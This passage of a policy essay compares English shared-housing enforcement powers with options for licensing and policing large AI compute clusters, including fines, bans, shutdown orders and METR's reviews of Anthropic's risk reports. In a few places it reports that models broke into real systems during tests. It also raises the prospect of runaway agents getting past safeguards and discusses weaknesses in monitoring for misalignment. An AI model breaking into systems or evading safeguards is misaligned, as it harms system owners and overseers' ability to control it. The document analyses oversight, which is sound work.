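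The Conversation's *Grenfell should have been a wake up call* points out that Smith's report did not comment on the overcrowding. But overcrowding and dangerous batteries made each other worse. If every tenant is equally likely to own a dangerous battery, a flat with 17 tenants is nearly six times as likely to contain one as a flat with three. In a fire, more people also have to get out through the same door.

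Even so, the same fire could have started in a flat with three law-abiding tenants. A landlord's duties over electrical equipment do not normally extend to a tenant's own bike, and licence conditions written before e-bikes became common would not have mentioned them. A council can add a condition about where tenants charge batteries, but keeping the most dangerous ones out of the shops requires a product standard. Similarly, customers of a compute cluster can bring in a model with abilities that nobody foresaw when the regulator wrote the licence.

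## Which enforcement powers carry over from houses to clusters?

English councils have powers that work faster than the criminal trial after the Shadwell fire, and a regulator of compute clusters could copy several of them. Powers that depend on a large, fixed site with a known operator transfer best, while those that rely on tenants or on someone else running the building transfer badly.

| Housing power | Current limit | Closest equivalent for a cluster | Which law has it | Does it transfer? |
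|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence of letting without a licence | Unlimited fine in court | Offence of running a large cluster without a licence | Singapore | Yes |
| Civil penalty | £40,000 for each offence | Fine linked to turnover | Singapore and the EU; the British Bill would add one | With changes |
| Rent repayment | 24 months' rent | Refund to the cluster's customers | Not in the US state AI laws or the EU's AI Act | No |
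| Refusal or loss of a licence | Lasts until the council grants a new one | The same | Singapore | Yes, with time for other customers to leave |
| Banning order | At least 12 months, with no upper limit | Ban on a company or an executive | Not in the US state AI laws or the EU's AI Act | With changes |
| Emergency prohibition | Immediate | Order to shut down a site or an AI system | The EU can order a model's withdrawal; Britain has only fire powers over the site | With changes |
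| Council takeover of management | 12 months, then up to five years | Administrator who runs the cluster | British energy law has a version | Only to keep services running |
| Licence fee | Cost of the scheme, within limits | Annual charge on operators | New York charges developers | Yes |

### Operating without a licence

Under section 72 of the Housing Act 2004, a council that finds an HMO without the licence it needs can prosecute anyone who controls or manages it. Prosecution can bring an unlimited fine, according to Fraser's *Landlord Fines and Penalties Under the Renters' Rights Act 2025*, a commercial guide. The council can instead impose a civil penalty without going to court, but it cannot do both for the same offence.

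The government's statutory guidance, *Civil penalties under the Renters' Rights Act 2025 and other housing legislation* (2025), requires councils to prove a housing offence beyond reasonable doubt before imposing a civil penalty, because they could have prosecuted instead. For a shared house, an officer can often prove this by finding out who lives there and how they are related. If the licensing threshold for data centres were 10 MW, a regulator could rely mostly on the electrical equipment and the meter readings.

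A breach of a threshold in operations per second would be harder to prove, and a case based on the total across several sites would depend on the operator's own records. The offence therefore carries over best where the legal threshold is something an inspector can check in the building, as it is in Singapore.

Some owners let a whole house to a company, which then lets the rooms. Since 1 May 2026, if such a house is unlicensed, a council has been able to penalise the owner as well as the company, because the licensing offence now covers any "superior landlord" further up the chain. Cornerstone Barristers' *Renters' Rights Act 2025* adds that councils gain the power to serve superior landlords of unlicensed premises with improvement notices, which order repairs.

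A cluster law would also need to make companies above the chip owner liable, because the chip owner could be a subsidiary with few assets. In the Shadwell case, the court could confiscate only £1.01 from one of the two landlords. If the property company that leased out the data hall were also liable, it would have a reason to ask to see the licence before letting anyone connect the chips.

### Fines and what they cost

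The maximum civil penalty for a housing offence rose from £30,000 to £40,000 on 1 May 2026. Norwich City Council's *Private sector housing standards* still gives the old figure, which now applies only to offences committed before that date. Lesser breaches, such as advertising a home without stating the rent, carry a maximum of £7,000, but the £40,000 maximum applies to all HMO licensing offences.

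The guidance gives councils a starting point for most offences. They then adjust it for the harm, the landlord's record and the money involved.

| Offence | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Letting an HMO without a licence | £17,000 |
| Knowingly letting too many people live in an HMO | £20,000 |
| Failing to take safety measures in an HMO | £20,000 |
| Ignoring an improvement notice | £25,000 |
| Breaching a banning order | £35,000 |

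Each breach of the management regulations is a separate offence, so a landlord with a blocked staircase and no gas safety certificate could receive two penalties. The landlord can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal and doesn't have to pay while the appeal continues, but the tribunal can increase the penalty as well as reduce it.

These sums are large for a small landlord. The terraced house brings in £26,000 a year at £100 a week for each of its five rooms, so the maximum penalty equals about 18 months' rent and the £17,000 starting point equals nearly eight.

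Fines are much smaller relative to revenue for the companies behind large clusters than for landlords. The next table shows this for two companies, one with revenue at the threshold for Singapore's resilience licence and the other at the threshold for the fuller duties in New York's RAISE Act.

| Maximum fine | Annual income | Time needed to earn the fine |
|---|---|---|
| England: £40,000 for letting without a licence | £26,000 | 18 months |
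| Singapore: 10% of local turnover for breaching a licence condition | S$100 million | 5 weeks |
| Singapore: S$3.75 million for operating unlicensed for a year after conviction | S$100 million | 2 weeks |
| New York: $1 million for a first violation | $500 million | 18 hours |

New York's maximum rises to $3 million for later violations, which the same company would earn in a little over two days. A first fine would have to be about $770 million to take 18 months' revenue, as the housing penalty does. The table uses income because profits are harder to compare. A landlord with a large mortgage may keep little of the rent, and a fast-growing AI company may make a loss.

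The 10,000-chip cluster gives a similar result. At $1.44 per chip-hour, the lowest rental price that Kapoor and Narayanan quoted in 2023, it would earn about $126 million a year if customers rented every chip all the time. New York's first fine of $1 million would equal about three days' rent. A week's suspension would cost the owner $2.4 million, so even a short suspension is a heavier penalty than the fine.

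The housing guidance says that a landlord should never profit from an offence and that the penalty should at least equal any profit, but the £40,000 limit still applies. Overfilling the Shadwell flat brought in about £80,000 a year more than three tenants would have paid, so one maximum penalty would have taken half of one year's extra rent. In a case like that, a council has to penalise several offences or prosecute, as Tower Hamlets did, so that a judge can confiscate the gains.

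Setting fines as a percentage of turnover removes the fixed limit, but the size of the fine then depends on which turnover the law counts. Singapore counts only turnover in Singapore. A developer could train a model there, sell it mostly in other countries and owe little more than the S$1 million that the law sets as an alternative. The British Bill's limit of 4% of worldwide turnover would be harder to reduce this way. Even so, a company that expected to beat its rivals to a valuable model might decide the fine was worth paying, and a regulator would then need the power to stop the work.

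### Refusing or revoking a licence

A council can revoke an HMO licence if the holder breaches its conditions seriously or repeatedly, or is no longer a fit and proper person. Revocation is slow because it does not take effect until the time for an appeal has passed or the appeal is over. Tenants may also lose their homes when the landlord can no longer let the house legally. The law partly addresses this by letting a council grant a three-month exemption to a landlord who is taking steps to stop using the house as a licensable HMO.

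A regulator that suspended or revoked a cluster's licence would have no tenants to rehouse, but it would have to consider the operator's other customers. A version of the three-month exemption would suit them, because the regulator could stop new training runs at once while giving them time to move their data.

Refusing a first licence would be harder for a cluster than for a shared house. A landlord who cannot get an HMO licence can still let the house to a family, but a company that cannot get a cluster licence may have spent billions of pounds on a building with few other uses. Ministers who had welcomed the investment would probably press the regulator to grant the licence. The law could reduce this pressure by requiring approval of the design before construction and a second check before the operator switches on the chips.

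### Banning people and companies

A banning order stops a person from letting or managing homes anywhere in England. A council applies to the First-tier Tribunal for one after a conviction for a serious housing offence. The order lasts at least 12 months and can apply to a company as well as an individual. Breaching it can lead to prison or a civil penalty, and the council can impose a further penalty if the breach continues for more than six months.

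Banning a company from running clusters would be a much bigger step than banning a landlord. England has many landlords, so others can let a banned landlord's rooms. Only a few companies run the largest clusters, and banning one of them could disrupt thousands of businesses that use its services. A regulator with no other serious sanction might therefore do nothing about violations.

A ban on an executive is more realistic because the company can keep operating under someone else. British courts can already disqualify company directors for up to 15 years. Under the housing guidance, councils can penalise a company's officers individually for an offence they agreed to, ignored or allowed through neglect. SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* reports on a debate about personal liability for data centre executives. A cluster law could name the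 senior person responsible for security and make that person's job depend on meeting the licence conditions. It would have to protect executives who report a problem promptly, or they would have a strong reason to hide it.

### Shutting down a site in an emergency

A council can make an emergency prohibition order if a serious hazard creates an imminent risk of serious harm to the people in a house. The order takes effect immediately and can cover the whole house or part of it, such as one bedroom. The fire authority's power to close premises also covers workplaces, so it can already close a data centre if the risk from fire is serious enough. Neither power covers the danger from an AI model running on the chips inside.

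Two parliamentarians tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in 2026. The first attempt, Labour MP *Alex Sobel's amendment* for the Bill's report stage in the Commons, would have allowed regulations to give ministers "last-resort powers". Ministers could have ordered the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system it was using, in an AI security or operational emergency. The Commons passed the Bill in June without this clause.

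Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords in September, soon after several developers admitted that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Kelly reports that he called it a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it damaged critical national infrastructure.

His proposal seems to have gone no further. The Lords were considering the Bill in Grand Committee, where members cannot vote and a single objection blocks a change. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt AI deployment among ten gaps in Britain's framework.

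#### The powers ministers proposed instead

The government wanted powers over data centres' suppliers, which ministers adapted from the law used to restrict equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in Britain's 5G networks (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). A minister could order a data centre to stop buying from a particular supplier, or to disable or remove equipment already installed. The government would have to announce that it had given an order, but could keep the supplier's name secret.

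UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* sets out the tests a minister would have to apply before making an order. The use of another company's goods or services must create a national security risk, and the order must be necessary and proportionate and allow reasonable time for any work it requires. Such an order is closer to making a landlord remove a dangerous boiler than to closing the house.

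The supplier power could cover a foreign AI model that a British data centre had bought. It would not cover a developer that ran its own model on its own chips, because there would be no outside supplier. The Bill also provides for national security directions to individual companies. These might cover such a developer, but only for dangers that ministers could treat as threats to national security.

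#### What a shutdown order would need

Sobel's clause distinguished a data centre from an AI system running in it, and a future law should do the same, to spare the site's other customers. The clause was less precise about when ministers could act. A housing officer has to find an imminent risk of serious harm, but people could disagree about whether a model that had got past one safeguard was an "operational emergency".

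Ministers would also need someone to alert them to the emergency. Narayan announced in October that the government would set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. That team could advise whether shutting down one site would be enough. It would also need to rehearse with operators, because an agent can do a great deal of damage while officials find out whom to call.

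### Taking over the management

When a landlord cannot or will not run an HMO properly, the council can take over. It must make an interim management order if a house needs a licence and has no reasonable prospect of getting one soon, or if the tenants' health or safety requires it. The interim order lasts up to a year, and a final order can follow for up to five more. The landlord still owns the house, but the council collects the rent, pays for repairs out of it and can hire a managing agent.

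Taking over the management of a shared house works because most managing agents could run most shared houses. A contractor could also take over a data centre's cooling, batteries and guards. Running the chips and the network would require people who knew that particular system, and nearly all of them would work for the company that had just lost control of it. Bringing in outsiders would also give more people access to the model weights.

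Britain has a better model in energy law. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, a court appointed special administrators, who kept the company's staff and continued to supply more than a million homes. If a cloud company lost its licence, a similar arrangement could keep its ordinary services running. The arrangement would be a poor way to deal with a dangerous training run, which a regulator would want to stop.

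The government's supplier amendments include a weaker option. A minister could make a company appoint a "skilled person", an approved security expert who helps it comply with an order. The expert would advise the existing managers, so the company would remain in charge.

### Paying for inspection

A regulator needs steady income to keep inspectors. Councils must spend the money from civil penalties on enforcing private renting rules or pass it to central government, so a council that catches more offenders can afford more officers. Funding inspectors from penalties would not work well for clusters, because with perhaps fifty licensed sites, a regulator might collect nothing for three years and then receive one very large fine, which the company would probably contest.

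Annual fees, which New York already charges large developers, would be more reliable, and large operators can easily afford them. Suppose a regulator employs 40 inspectors at $200,000 each and divides the $8 million among 50 sites. Each site would pay $160,000 a year, about 0.13% of what the 10,000-chip cluster could earn in rent.

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026) records that the British Bill makes "significant changes to the regulatory funding model". Some peers doubted that the money would be enough. Viscount Camrose and two colleagues proposed that most of the Bill should not take effect until ministers had published a plan for funding the regulators over the first three financial years.

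### Who would inspect a cluster?

Council officers can visit without notice if they suspect that somebody is letting an HMO without a licence. They can usually see what they are looking for, such as extra beds or a missing fire door. Inspectors making a surprise visit to a cluster could find an unlocked cage or an unsafe battery room, but they would learn very little about the models.

In Britain, the powers and the expertise belong to different bodies. Ofcom would supervise data centres under the Bill, but its experience is in communications. The AI Security Institute has people who can test models, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that it is not a regulator. Developers cooperate with the institute voluntarily, so it may not see a model before release, and it cannot require a company to act if they disagree about a risk. Clement-Jones's Lords amendments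 included a clause to give the institute inspection and enforcement powers.

He also wanted any company with a recognised security certificate, such as ISO/IEC 27001, to count as meeting the matching legal duties unless the regulator had reasonable grounds to think otherwise. This would free inspectors for riskier sites, but such a certificate is weak evidence that a network is secure.

#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

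METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has done the closest thing so far to an independent inspection of a frontier developer. Anthropic writes internal reports on the risks from its own models and publishes shorter versions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions.

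METR's reviewers had limited access, working only from the internal report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An inspector who saw only the public version would have formed too favourable a view.

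METR had much fuller access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from the models the company had on 15 July. But it found that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

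METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and publish its main conclusions, but the public learned less about the reasons for them. This arrangement is reasonable for a voluntary review, but a regulator should not need the company's permission to publish a finding. The regulator could still protect trade secrets, provided that it, rather than the company, decided what counted as one.

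Even skilled reviewers with good access may not reach a firm answer. METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh them. Housing officers rarely face this difficulty when inspecting a fire door. A breach of a licence condition that depends on such judgements would be hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt, so the regulator might need the power to demand more testing or a pause without first proving an offence.

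The evidence in these reviews also came from company reports and internal data, most of which a regulator could not have obtained through a right to enter the cluster. The regulator would need a right to demand information from the developer, whoever owned the chips.

### Who would complain?

Tenants can report a landlord who lets without a licence, so councils do not have to find every unlicensed house themselves. They can also gain from this, because a tribunal can make the landlord pay back rent under a rent repayment order. The Renters' Rights Act raised the maximum from 12 months' rent to 24. The five tenants in the terraced house could each claim up to £10,400, or £52,000 in total. The landlord would owe this on top of any civil penalty. Where public money paid the rent, the council can claim it back instead.

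The order covers letting without a licence but not the separate offence of overfilling a licensed house, so it would not have covered the overcrowding in Shadwell after the council granted the licence. Tenants may also be too afraid to complain, as some were in Shadwell. The abolition of "no-fault" evictions in May 2026 should help a little, because a landlord now needs a legal reason to evict a tenant.

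Rent repayment would produce absurd results for a cluster. At $1.44 per chip-hour, a developer would pay about $35 million to rent 10,000 chips for 100 days. If it could reclaim that money because the cluster had no licence, it would get its training run for free and keep the model. Tenants deserve their rent back because they bore the risk of fire, but a cluster's customer may have created the risk. Most of the people in danger have never paid the operator, so they would have nothing to reclaim.

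People harmed by what runs on a cluster are badly placed to complain about it. If an AI agent breaks into someone's computer, the owner may not notice, and has no way to tell which cluster the agent was running on. Neighbours might report noise or smoke, but they cannot see a training run. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists inadequate liability and redress as one of the ten gaps it identifies. Even if the law gave victims a better claim for damages, they would usually discover the harm only after it had happened.

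Employees are the closest equivalent to tenants, because they are inside the building or the company and can see what happens there. The three American state laws give them some protection, but the committee considers British whistleblowers insufficiently protected. Employees who report a problem also have no equivalent to the tenant's claim for repayment of rent.

A regulator could pay whistleblowers. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, gives them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. A 30% share of Singapore's maximum fine for a company with S$100 million in turnover would be S$3 million. The same share of New York's maximum for a first violation would be $300,000, which might not persuade an engineer to risk a career in an industry with so few employers.
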